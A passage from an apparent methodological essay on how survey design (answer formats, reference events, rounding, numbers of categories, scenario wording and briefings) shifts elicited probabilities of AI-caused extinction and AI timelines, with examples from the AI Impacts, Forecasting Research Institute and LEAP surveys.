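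Reference events can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed lower than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. Rodriguez's new answer was higher than the lightning figure, so she had used that figure as evidence and not just moved towards it. She could do this because she knew something about allergies. Comparing AI-caused extinction with being struck by lightning is much harder, because the two have almost nothing in common.

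The best evidence on the separate effects of format and reference events comes from research on everyday hazards. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments in which people estimated the chances of unlikely hazards on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some first saw a risk ladder, which ranks other risks by likelihood, or a set of comparison risks. The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and seeing other risks did not reduce this effect. Seeing comparison risks did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, while estimates for more common hazards changed less.

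So both changes the institute made can probably move answers, although the experiments don't show how much each contributed to the drop from 5%. They also don't establish that comparison risks help people judge rare events well. If people usually overestimate rare hazards, anything that lowers their answers will make them more accurate on average, even if it teaches them nothing about the hazard. If comparison risks improved people's understanding, one might expect their numerical estimates to agree better with their ratings on other kinds of scale, but the experiments found no evidence of this. Researchers can at least check whether lower answers are more accurate for lightning or bee stings, but nobody knows whether they are for extinction.

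Many respondents probably had only a vague attitude such as "very unlikely", so there may be no true estimate to find in either survey. Their answers are good evidence that most of the public in 2022 did not expect AI to cause extinction by 2100, but very poor evidence of how small the public thought the chance was. A government weighing the cost of a safety measure against the public's estimate of the risk could therefore justify almost any decision by choosing which survey to use.

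### Would experts' answers fall too?

People usually quote estimates from experts and superforecasters rather than the public. In a comment on the announcement, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, speaking personally, wrote that the researchers had been surprised by the size of the effect but thought it had probably affected tournament participants less, because most of the experts had already formed views on the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another reader agreed that the effect was probably smaller for these groups but replied that it could still be enormous. If the public's answers fell by a factor of nearly a million, the experts' could fall by a factor of a thousand and still be "less affected".

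Karger told Rodriguez that the institute had not run the experiment on experts or superforecasters by September 2024. But the tournament data give some support to his colleague. Participants typed in percentages, many of them extremely small. The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, and for 2100 their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one. The 29 AI experts' estimates for 2030 ranged over roughly ten orders of magnitude, but for 2100 nearly all of them gave somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Their tiny numbers for 2030 suggest that they could also have entered tiny numbers for 2100, but most chose not to.

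That argument doesn't carry over easily to the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents have much less time for each question. AI Impacts has replied to the suggestion that "5%" might mean something far smaller. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Many other respondents gave 10%, 50% or more. If 5% meant a minuscule chance, either these higher answers were confused too, or respondents were oddly split between those who thought the risk was large and those who thought it was almost nil.

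This answers the worry about rounding well, but the worry about Khan's 15% less well. A respondent can pick 5% without rounding, because it sounds right for an unlikely disaster. Divided opinion is also not very unusual. Karger's institute later brought together 22 people chosen for their disagreement about AI risk, and the worried group put the risk at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%.

Suppose the sceptics are right about the low answers, and everyone who answered below 10% really meant zero. Among respondents who received the survey's general wording in October 2023, 47% gave 10% or more and the mean was 16.2%. The other 53% contributed less than 0.53 × 10 = 5.3 percentage points to the mean, so counting their answers as zero would leave it at 10.9% or more. The median, however, would fall from 5% to zero. A reader who suspects that respondents use 5% loosely should put more weight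 on the mean, or on the share who answered at least 10%, but would still have to believe that the people who gave high answers meant them.

AI Impacts also notes that it knows of only one case in which researchers observed the huge drop, and that even if the drop proves common, the lower answers might not be more reliable. It adds that people who think hard about AI risk should eventually come across other unlikely events. If that were enough to lower their estimates, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI should give lower probabilities than everyone else, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. This argument is less persuasive than it looks, because worrying about AI is a reason to think about it, and people who considered the risk and dismissed it may have soon stopped thinking about it.

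The direct test would be to give half the respondents in the next AI Impacts survey a "1 in X" question with no reference events. In the meantime, researchers can compare formats on questions that have known answers. Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, that was still at an early stage in September 2024. After a few hundred participants, some formats seemed to produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, though he did not know whether this would hold up. Such results apply to AI risk only if a format that helps people estimate deaths from lightning also helps them estimate the risk from AI. That is plausible for errors in handling decimals, but lightning deaths have a known rate that people can be reminded of, and extinction doesn't. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues,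 2025), the journal article on the tournament, acknowledges limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

### Rounding, and answering 50% for "no idea"

People usually round their probabilities, which distorts small probabilities most. Someone who believes 52% and writes 50% gives an answer about 4% too low, while someone who believes 0.1% and writes 1% gives an answer ten times too high. Both errors are small in percentage points, but anyone who multiplies the second answer by the number of people alive will calculate 80 million expected deaths instead of 8 million.

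AI Impacts accepts that many of its respondents who answered 0% or 1% may have meant a tiny fraction of a percent. It notes that this doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean, which is true when the median is 5%. But if most people in a survey answer 0% or 1%, rounding could determine the headline figure.

The designer can reduce the problem by saying that decimals are welcome and making sure the answer box accepts them. Web forms that accept only whole numbers force respondents whose estimate is below 0.5% to choose between zero, which sounds like certainty, and an overestimate. The designer can also ask in two steps. Respondents first say whether the chance is above 1 in 10, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrow it down within that range. This makes them decide how many zeros they mean, which matters most for small chances.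 But the ranges may influence their answers, as any list of options can.

Answers in the middle of the scale present a different problem. The psychologists Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Baruch Fischhoff studied why surveys contain more answers of exactly 50% than one would expect. They argued that many people use the number as they use "fifty-fifty" in conversation, to mean that they have no idea. Someone who has never thought about AI and extinction may write 50% for this reason, and a researcher will count her among the most alarmed people in the sample.

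A fairly small number of such answers can distort the mean. If 90% of respondents give answers averaging 10%, and the remaining 10% write 50% because they don't know, the overall mean is 14% (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50). The median would probably change little, but it is vulnerable to people who write 5% to mean "almost certainly not". These distortions are a good reason to publish the whole distribution.

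*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI systems will have experiences of their own, explained its percentage scale beforehand. The instructions defined 0% as certain never to occur, 50% as "equally likely as unlikely" and 100% as certain to occur, so anyone who read them carefully would know that 50% was a definite claim. A "don't know" option would help respondents who still had no answer. Without one, they have to invent a number or leave the question blank.

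But the instructions don't explain small chances. They describe everything below 50% as "more likely not to occur than to occur", which fits both 40% and 1 in a million. And because they reserve 0% for people who are certain, a sceptic who is almost certain might answer 1%, the next whole number. A survey on extinction could reuse the explanation of 50% and add two or three lines about the bottom of the scale, for instance that 1% means 1 in 100 and 0.01% means 1 in 10,000. Unlike a list of the odds of lightning strikes and lottery wins, these lines would explain the notation without suggesting a comparison. They would still show respondents small numbers, so a careful designer would test the survey with and without them.

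### Lists, words and lines

Many surveys offer a list of answers instead of a blank box. In one online survey about AI, respondents had to choose the probability of an existential catastrophe from 33 options. Fourteen were below 10%, starting at 0.0001%, and only two were above 90%. Someone who had run a similar survey with an open question objected that offering so many low options would make low answers seem normal.

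The television-viewing experiments support the general point, but it is hard to predict which way this list would push people. The middle option, 20%, is higher than most groups' median answer to an extinction question, so it would have pulled up the answers of respondents who took the middle to be typical. But respondents who noticed how many options were below 10% would have given lower answers.

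Any list of answers has a middle and two ends, so it suggests which answers are usual, however the options are spaced. If the list runs 0–10%, 10–20% and so on up to 100%, a person who believes the risk is 1 in a million is in the same category as one who believes it is 9%, and that category is at the extreme. If each option is instead ten times the one before, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, the middle of the list is around 1 in 1,000 and a person who believes the risk is 10% is at the extreme. An open box suggests less, although a percentage sign after it still brings to mind the numbers from 0 to 100.

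If the survey has to use an answer list, because it is done by phone or its results must be comparable with those of an older questionnaire, the designer could give half the sample a list with more low options and the other half a list with more high ones. If both lists include a threshold such as 10%, and about the same share of people in each half answers above it, readers can trust that share even if they can't trust the finer detail.

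Some polls replace numbers with words. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 66% chose "not at all likely", the lowest answer available. When the period was 50 years, 46% chose it. The difference suggests that people paid attention to the deadline. But "not at all likely" could mean zero, 1 in a million or 2%, so it is no more precise than choosing the lowest reference event available.

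Official bodies sometimes try to fix the meaning of such words by attaching a range of numbers to each. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how well this works with 1,202 people. Some saw probabilities in words, some in numbers and some in both. Numbers, with or without words, led to better agreement with the official meanings than words alone, helped people tell low probabilities from high ones, and made them less likely to default to 50%. Adding words to the numbers didn't help further. Participants interpreted someone else's probabilities, so the experiment doesn't directly test how people report their own, but it gives a survey designer little reason to prefer words.

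A sliding scale lets respondents mark a place on a line without committing themselves to a figure. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes trying this with medical experts who had to estimate many probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. The horizontal line was marked only 0, 0.5 and 1, and the experts felt uncomfortable with it because it gave them so little to go on. When they had to put several estimates on the same line, they seemed to space the marks so that they looked neat. Someone who rates the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics on the same line might do the same. Small probabilities are also hard to mark, since 0.1% on a 10-centimetre line is a tenth of a millimetre from zero.

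The same researchers tried asking for frequencies. They told the experts to imagine a hundred patients with the cancer and certain other characteristics, and say how many would show a particular symptom. The disease is so rare in the Netherlands that the experts found it hard or even impossible to picture a hundred patients. Extinction is a more extreme case because there is only one human species. If respondents are asked how many of 1,000 worlds like ours would survive the century, they have to count things nobody has ever seen.

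*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It also advises against comparing "1 in x" figures that have different denominators, which is a problem for any survey that asks about several risks in this format. People may not see at once that 1 in 800 is a larger chance than 1 in 5,000. With a fixed denominator, as in "x in 100,000", the larger number always means the larger risk. But if respondents can enter only whole numbers, they can't give a chance between zero and 1 in 100,000.

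The "1 in X" format has the reverse limitation, because it can't express most high probabilities. If X has to be a whole number, the possible answers are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and so on, with nothing between 50% and 100%. A respondent who thinks catastrophe is 70% likely would have to choose one of those two or, if decimals were allowed, answer "1 in 1.43". Such respondents may be rare among the public. But in surveys of AI researchers, a quarter of respondents give at least 25%, and the format would be awkward for this group, whose answers strongly affect the mean.

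### Naming the year or naming the probability

A question about when something will happen can take two forms. In the fixed-years format, respondents give the probability that the event will happen by a given year. In the fixed-probabilities format, they give the year by which the event will reach a given probability. The AI Impacts survey, for example, asks some people how likely human-level AI is within 10, 20 and 40 years, and others how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

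Someone who sees a 50% chance of human-level AI within 30 years should answer "50%" when asked for the probability within 30 years (the fixed-years format) and "30 years" when asked when the probability will reach 50% (the fixed-probabilities format). But in the October 2023 survey, fixed-years answers put the 50% date 34 years away, while fixed-probabilities answers put it 17 years away.

To see what this means for a particular date, suppose that the chance of human-level AI arriving is the same every year until it does. If it takes h years to reach a 50% chance, the probability within t years is

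P(t) = 1 − 0.5<sup>t/h</sup>.

For 20 years, this gives about 33% when h is 34 and about 56% when h is 17. Using one half of the sample, a newspaper could report that researchers think human-level AI will probably not arrive within 20 years; using the other half, it could report that they think it probably will. Respondents were assigned to the formats at random, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance differences between the two groups.

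The 2016 survey had already found the same pattern. Researchers who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a median answer of 40 years. Others, who were asked for the probability of human-level AI within 40 years, gave a median of 30%. If the yearly chance is constant, a 30% chance within 40 years implies a 50% chance within about 78 years, so the fixed-years format again put the 50% date roughly twice as far away.

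Nobody has established why the two formats produce different answers. The fixed-probabilities format may encourage people to assume that the event will happen, since the question is when the chance will reach 90%, not whether it ever will. A respondent who thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody ever builds human-level AI cannot sensibly name a year for 90%, but in the fixed-years format she can keep her answers at or below 70% however distant the year. People may also dislike giving high probabilities for anything so uncertain, which would lower the answers in the fixed-years format. Or they may dislike naming dates long after their own deaths, which would make the dates in the fixed-probabilities format earlier. Anchoring could also contribute, because one group reads a list of years and the other a list of probabilities.

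AI Impacts combines the two formats, so the date it published from its 2023 survey, 2047, falls between the dates that each format would give alone. If the yearly chance is assumed to be constant, averaging the two curves equally gives a 50% chance after about 24 years, which is also 2047. The real curves have a more complicated shape, so the exact match is partly luck. If three-quarters of the respondents had received the fixed-years format, the average would have reached 50% after about 28 years, in 2051. The combined date therefore depends on how many people the designer assigns to each format. An equal split is a sensible convention, but it would be the right correction only if the two formats were wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions.

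AI Impacts gives each respondent the same date format throughout the survey to reduce confusion. This also keeps a person's answers about different technologies comparable. The drawback is that respondents don't see their own inconsistencies. If a respondent said 17 years for a 50% chance, the survey could show her the probability this implies for some other year and ask whether she agrees. The researchers could learn from her reaction whether she had thought about the whole probability curve or only about the number on the screen. The follow-up question would also change her answer, so it suits a survey of considered judgement better than a poll.

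*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* used the same design for its forecasts, with each respondent answering in either the fixed-date or the fixed-probability format. This is a useful precaution for any new survey about when a technology will arrive. A survey that uses only one format may give a precise, repeatable result, but its readers cannot tell whether the other format would have doubled or halved the predicted number of years.

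*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared two related formats on forecasting questions that can be scored. In the study, 1,147 people answered 36 questions about uncertain quantities in both formats. In the quantile format, they named the values that they thought the quantity had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below, which is the fixed-probabilities approach applied to any number. In the probability format, they gave probabilities for five ranges chosen in advance. People's accuracy was considerably more consistent from one question to another in the quantile format, so fewer questions were needed to identify the good forecasters. But participants also made more errors and showed more signs of misunderstanding in that format.

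These results are easy to misapply because a format that makes good forecasters stand out more clearly does not necessarily make the average forecast more accurate. A tournament organiser may want to rank people, but a survey designer wants to know when the typical researcher expects something. Misunderstandings of the format also matter more in AI surveys, because tournament participants can practise, whereas a researcher who fills in a questionnaire once a year may not notice that she has given a later date for a 10% chance than for a 50% chance. Survey software can flag that mistake for her to check.

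### Choosing by purpose

For an extinction question, the fixed-years format is the better choice. A fixed-probabilities question such as "by what year will there be a 5% chance that AI has caused human extinction?" has no answer for someone who thinks the chance will never exceed 3%, and in some groups most respondents think this. The fixed-probabilities format is reasonable for asking when a technology will arrive if nearly everyone expects it eventually, though a designer who can recruit the extra respondents should use both formats and publish the date from each alongside any average.

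Asking for a percentage in an open box remains the most practical way to compare groups with each other or with earlier surveys. Most existing figures take that form, and people on both sides of 50% can express their views in it. Researchers who change formats should give the old format to part of the sample for at least one round, so that they can tell a change of opinion from an effect of the new question.

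If a survey is meant to help someone weigh costs against benefits, distinguishing 1% from 0.001% matters more than distinguishing 40% from 50%, and an ordinary percentage question does this poorly. The survey could instead ask for "1 in X" or use the two-step question. It should include reference events only if a random part of the sample doesn't see them, and the events should cover the whole range of plausible answers rather than being mostly near-impossible.

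All of these surveys can include an inexpensive check. After the respondent answers, the screen can repeat her answer in another notation and let her change it: "You answered 5%. That is the same as 1 in 20. Is this what you meant?" *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving readers a figure in more than one format for a similar reason. Storing both the original and revised answers lets researchers compare the originals with previous years and count the people who switched to a much smaller figure after seeing 1 in 20.

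## Offering scenarios or categories instead of a single event

A survey can describe several possible futures and ask respondents to divide 100% probability among them. Unlike answers to a single question about extinction, these answers show whether someone who fears a disaster also expects great benefits. But the designer has to decide how many futures to list and how to describe each, and both decisions affect the probabilities people give.

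### How the number of categories affects the answer

Suppose a survey asks for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week. A respondent who hasn't seen a forecast may think of two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't, and answer about 50%. If the survey instead describes the same event as next week's hottest day being Sunday, she may think of seven possible days and answer about 14%.

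The example comes from experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003 and that Ding and Feldman describe in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. In one of the original experiments, 49% of people whose questions suggested many possibilities gave exactly the equal share, such as one in seven, compared with 19% of people whose questions suggested only two. The effect also appeared when people had some evidence. After reading part of a recommendation letter, they gave a job candidate a median chance of 40% if the question suggested two outcomes and 23% if it suggested more. The original experiments had fewer than 100 participants each. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five studies with 603 Americans and found a weaker effect in most of the scenarios. They found no consistent support for it in one of the probability questions or in a choice between bets.

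Partition dependence is the tendency of people's probability estimates to change with the number and kind of categories offered. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Support theory could explain part of the effect, since a longer list reminds people of more possibilities. Fox and Clemen conclude that such reminders, ambiguous category names and guesses about what the researcher wants can't fully account for it. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. AI researchers' knowledge of AI may not help them much in estimating the probability of extinction.

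*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a model in which a person's answer mixes her support for the event with an equal share for every category. A simple version is

stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief,

where n is the number of categories and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the equal share. If w is 0, she reports her belief. If w is 1, she gives every category the same probability. The table shows what happens when w is 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration.

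| Number of categories | Equal share | Stated, if belief is 2% | Stated, if belief is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11.6% | 26% |
| 5 | 20% | 5.6% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.6% | 18% |

With two categories, the person who believes 2% gives an answer almost six times too high, while the person who believes 20% is off by less than a third. Partition dependence is therefore a particular problem for extinction questions, because many people believe the probability is low. An ordinary extinction question has two unlisted categories, since the event either happens or doesn't.

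Longer lists are not necessarily more accurate. With 50 categories, the person who believes 2% would answer 2%, but only because the equal share happens to be 2%. With more than 50, her answer would be too low.

The designer also decides which categories to split. Suppose a survey has five categories, one of them for disasters, and the designer splits that one into "human extinction" and "other disasters". If the respondent's 2% belief divides equally between them, her stated total for disasters rises from 5.6% to about 8.3%, with about 4.1% for each category. Splitting one of the good outcomes instead would have lowered her answer for disasters to 4.9%.

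### Five categories for AI's long-run effect

The AI Impacts survey has a question of this kind, which Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, gives in full. Respondents assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, and divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity in the long run. The best category is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as its example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as its example. Between them are a mostly good outcome, a roughly neutral one and a mostly bad one.

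Grace and colleagues report that 2,704 people answered in October 2023. The median for the worst category was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. In 2022 the median was also 5%, but the mean was 14%, and 48% gave at least 10%. A separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers used the same categories, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2% and a mean of 7% for the worst one.

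A respondent with no views might put 20% in each of the five categories. The 2022 averages that Grace reports are not far from this, at 24%, 26%, 18%, 17% and 14%, from best to worst. But averages can't show partition dependence, because five people who were each certain of a different category would also produce averages of exactly 20%.

Individual answers are more informative. In the simple model, no answer can be lower than w/n, so a low answer limits how large w can be. In October 2023, about 42% of respondents gave the worst category less than 5%, so their w was below 0.25. In the same survey, 36% gave zero to "extremely good", "extremely bad" or both, which in the model requires a w of zero. At least a third of the sample therefore either didn't start from equal shares or adjusted in a way the model doesn't describe. A respondent who gave the worst category 10% might have believed that,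 or might have believed much less and adjusted too little from 20%.

The five-category question can also be compared with the single extinction questions, since each participant in 2023 was supposed to get one of those as well. The mean was 16.2% for the general extinction wording and 9% for "extremely bad", the worst of the five categories. If anything, one would expect the second figure to be higher, because "extremely bad" seems to include everything in the general wording, and the five-category question also assumes that human-level AI exists, which should make a disaster more likely.

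Partition dependence would produce a gap in this direction, because it pulls answers towards 50% when there are two categories and towards 20% when there are five. These percentages differ by 30 points, so the observed gap of 7.2 points would require a w of 0.24. If everyone had that w, nobody could have given less than 12% for the general wording, but the median was 5%. A minority could still have caused the gap if, having no idea of the answer, they wrote 50% when there were two outcomes and 20% when there were five, but about a quarter of respondents would have had to do this, which seems too many. In 2022 the gap was only 1.7 points, though just 149 people received the general wording that year. Partition dependence may well contribute to the difference, but these results can't show how much.

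Because the medians for the five-category question and the extinction questions are similar, Grace and colleagues also suggest that most of the probability in "extremely bad" is for extinction or permanent disempowerment rather than lesser disasters. This may be right, but similar medians are weak evidence for it. A question with two categories may distort answers by a different amount than one with five, and people's preference for round numbers makes a shared median of 5% fairly likely anyway.

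The question is probably better for tracking changes in concern than for measuring its level. If w and the number of categories stay the same, subtracting one year's answers from another's cancels the equal-share term and leaves 1 − w times the change in belief. The number of categories didn't change between 2022 and 2023, so it can't explain the fall in the mean from 14% to 9%. A designer who improves the list loses this advantage unless part of the sample still gets the old list.

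### Three scenarios for 2030

In its first survey, in mid-2025, the LEAP panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They covered what AI would be able to do, whether or not anyone used it. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and finishes years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues report that experts gave an average of 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

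With three options, the equal share is 33%, close enough to 28% and 23% that the number of options has little effect on them. If w were 0.2, the underlying figures would be about 27% and 20%. The moderate scenario's 49% may be partly due to its position in the middle of the list, or it may be what the experts expected.

A bigger problem is what the scenarios describe. Murphy and colleagues' original summary described slow progress as a plateau near current levels, with few improvements. The text respondents read was much more specific. In that text, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song that listeners would judge as good as a major record label's, and it can plan and book a week's family holiday. In some modern homes, robots load the dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help.

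*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even this slowest scenario assumed a great deal of progress. Respondents who expected almost no progress had no scenario to choose and no "none of these" option. The post argued that the set could anchor people's answers by presenting something close to human-level AI as the minimum. As evidence, its author later cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, after the slow scenario's date. The comparison is rough because the two descriptions of a robot don't match exactly.

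One of the report's authors, speaking personally, replied that the survey had asked for the "best matching" scenario, so a future with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow because it is closer to that scenario than to the others. The instructions also told respondents to choose the best overall match even if they disagreed with the descriptions or expected fast progress in some areas and slow progress in others. He added that more scenarios would make the survey longer and might lead to careless answers, and that other questions on the panel covered a wider range of outcomes. He agreed, though, that the report should have included the words "best matching" when giving the results.

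Assigning every future to the nearest scenario answers the complaint that the options are incomplete, because someone who expects no progress at all can put 100% on "slow". But the descriptions still determine where one category ends and the next begins. For example, if the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios are at 40, 60 and 80 on a scale of progress where 0 means no improvement since 2025, any future below 50 is closest to "slow". If the designer replaces the slow scenario with one in which nothing improves, at 0, the boundary drops to 30, and the original slow scenario at 40 now counts as moderate. The average probability given to the lowest category could then fall well below 28% without anyone changing their mind about AI.

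The reply also doesn't rule out anchoring. Respondents may assume that the researchers chose a sensible lower limit and raise their own expectations to match. The post's author fairly pointed out that one version of a question can't show how large this effect is. The report's author said that the panel was testing framing effects and would publish more about them.

Respondents also disagreed about what AI could already do. According to the report's author, some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, while the post's author thought it described something near or equal to artificial general intelligence. Two people who expected the same improvement by 2030 could therefore have chosen different scenarios. A commenter proposed making "no significant improvement in AI capabilities from 2025" the lowest option and asking about current abilities separately. This would have helped,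 because respondents could have agreed that AI would not improve much without agreeing on what it can do now.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The original criticism of the LEAP question missed another fault. Respondents predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than giving the scenario's probability. The report nevertheless said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

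The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability she gives that scenario. For example, she might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 25% of the panel to choose slow, 50% moderate and 25% rapid. Her correct answer for "rapid" would then be 25%, although she thinks there is no chance of rapid progress. The post compares this with an election forecast, in which a candidate's expected 55% share of the vote is not his probability of winning.

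For an expert who is uncertain about AI, the calculation is harder. Suppose she sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid"; if it doesn't, she expects 15% of them to choose it anyway. The average share she should expect is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%.

This is close to the published 23%, though her own probability is less than half that. If she gives the most likely share instead of the average, she will answer 15%. The average share equals her probability only in special cases, such as when she expects the whole panel to agree on the correct scenario.

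Nobody knows how many respondents made this kind of calculation. Many probably read three long descriptions, forgot the exact question and gave the probability of each scenario instead. At least one superforecaster later said he had done so. The published average therefore mixes predictions of votes with ordinary probabilities.

The institute asked about votes because it can count them in 2030 and score the predictions, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. By 2 December 2025 it had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The sentence is now accurate, but correcting it can't supply the probability that most readers wanted.

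A later survey of economists and AI experts, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, used the same scenarios with a better question. It asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The uncertain expert in the example would answer 10%, as long as she expected another scenario to be most common whenever progress wasn't rapid. Answers to this question can also be scored in 2030. But the survey showed respondents the earlier panel's average answers just before they gave their own, which created a new possible anchor.

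Estimates of catastrophic risk depend on how likely these scenarios are. In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports separate medians for scenarios with slow and rapid progress by 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Expert median, slow progress | Expert median, rapid progress |
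|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The overall risk is the sum of these answers, each multiplied by the probability of its scenario. For 2100, rapid progress contributes 2.3 percentage points if its probability is 23%, but only 1 point if its probability is 10%. An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 10% probability can still predict that about 23% of panelists will vote for "rapid", so treating predicted vote shares as probabilities could more than double this part of the estimate. Multiplying medians is only a rough guide to what the group believes, but the same problem would arise with a single expert's answers. People who expect AI to stay at its present level also can't give a risk estimate for the future they think most likely, because even the slow scenario includes improvements.

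### Building a set of categories

The categories should cover every possible future without overlapping. Clear boundaries do this better than descriptions of typical cases. If the survey uses descriptions, the instructions should say that the slowest scenario includes anything slower and the fastest includes anything faster, and published results should repeat this. For AI's long-run effect, extinction should be a separate category, because readers can't tell how much of the probability given to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" is for extinction. Splitting the category will probably raise the total for bad outcomes slightly, so the designer should not compare that total directly with earlier rounds.

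Any question about progress should include an option for little or no change, even if the designer thinks it very unlikely. The institute's concern about survey length is reasonable when each scenario takes several paragraphs, but this option takes only a sentence: "At the end of 2030, AI can do little that it couldn't do in June 2025." Respondents who think it impossible can enter zero.

Varying the number of categories shows how much the list affects the answers. Random halves of the sample could see an identically worded category for extinction, with the remaining futures divided into two categories for one half and nine for the other. If the average for extinction is about the same in both halves, the number of categories has little effect. If the averages differ, the simple model gives a rough correction. With three and ten categories, the equal shares are 33.3% and 10%, so dividing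 the difference between the averages by 23.3 points gives an estimate of w. For example, averages of 8.3% and 3.6% differ by 4.7 points, which gives a w of about 0.2 and an average belief of about 2%. This assumes that the model is right and that w is the same for everyone, which the 2023 answers make doubtful, so the survey should also publish the uncorrected averages.

Choosing numbers of categories that are far apart helps, because with five and ten categories the same w would produce a difference of only 2 points, which is hard to detect when individual answers vary widely. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* also offers a way to reduce partition dependence, based on a mathematical property of its model, but the evidence that this method works is preliminary.

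A survey that needs a forecast of only one scenario can ask about that scenario alone. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports timelines that the LEAP panel gave for rapid progress alone in April and May 2026. With this approach, the designers don't have to choose other scenarios, but a question about one event still has two categories, and the answers may still drift towards 50%.

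## What different kinds of background information do to the answer

A briefing before an extinction question can change the answer in two ways. It may provide evidence that should change a careful respondent's mind. It may also make a number or an idea salient, so that having it in mind shifts her estimate even though she has learned nothing about the risk.

### The same shift from evidence and from an irrelevant number

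Suppose the vision researcher starts out thinking that AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction, which is odds of 2 to 98. She then reads about a test result that is three times likelier if the risk is real than if it isn't. The rule for taking such evidence into account is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio says how many times likelier the evidence is if the risk is real. Here it is 3, so her odds become 6 to 98 and her probability 6/104, or about 5.8%.

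Now suppose that instead of reading about the test, she reads on the page before the question that 40% of the people taking the survey work in industry. This has no bearing on extinction, but if her answer moves a tenth of the way from 2% towards 40%, she will also say 5.8% (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40). A researcher who compared her with an unbriefed colleague would find her answer 3.8 points higher in both cases.

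Comparing a briefed group with an unbriefed control group shows how much the briefing changes answers, but not why. If the briefing contains a number, a third group can see the same number attached to something irrelevant, and any shift in its answers is anchoring. If the briefing is a text, a third group can read an equally long article about AI that doesn't mention catastrophe, which shows how much a few minutes of thinking about AI changes answers by itself.

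A survey can also give some respondents a text that mentions extinction as often as the alarming text but gives evidence against it. The evidence in the two texts should move answers in opposite directions. If unbriefed respondents average 10%, readers of the alarming text 16% and readers of the reassuring text 12%, then something besides the evidence is raising the answers. The test is imperfect, because someone who had never heard of the risk might take a long rebuttal as a sign that serious people worry about it.

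A briefing can also mislead even when every item in it is true. Suppose there are six independent facts about AI. Three are each three times as likely if the risk is real, and the other three are each three times as likely if it isn't. Someone who starts at 2% and learns all six stays at 2%, because the facts cancel out. If she reads only the three alarming ones, her odds are multiplied by 27, from 2:98 to 54:98, and she ends up at about 36%.

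A respondent could avoid being misled by background facts if she knew how the designer had chosen them. If the designer always picks the three most alarming facts, they tell her very little, because the designer would have found three whether or not the risk is real. But respondents usually assume that the researcher has chosen fairly. Presenting equal numbers of facts on each side doesn't guarantee fairness, since the full evidence may lean one way.

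### Figures about the present

A current statistic seems like the least controversial background information to give a forecaster. Anyone predicting how much people will use AI in 2030 needs to know roughly how much they use it now. Without a figure, respondents will start from their own guesses, which may differ widely. Murphy and colleagues gave the LEAP panel baseline data for this reason.

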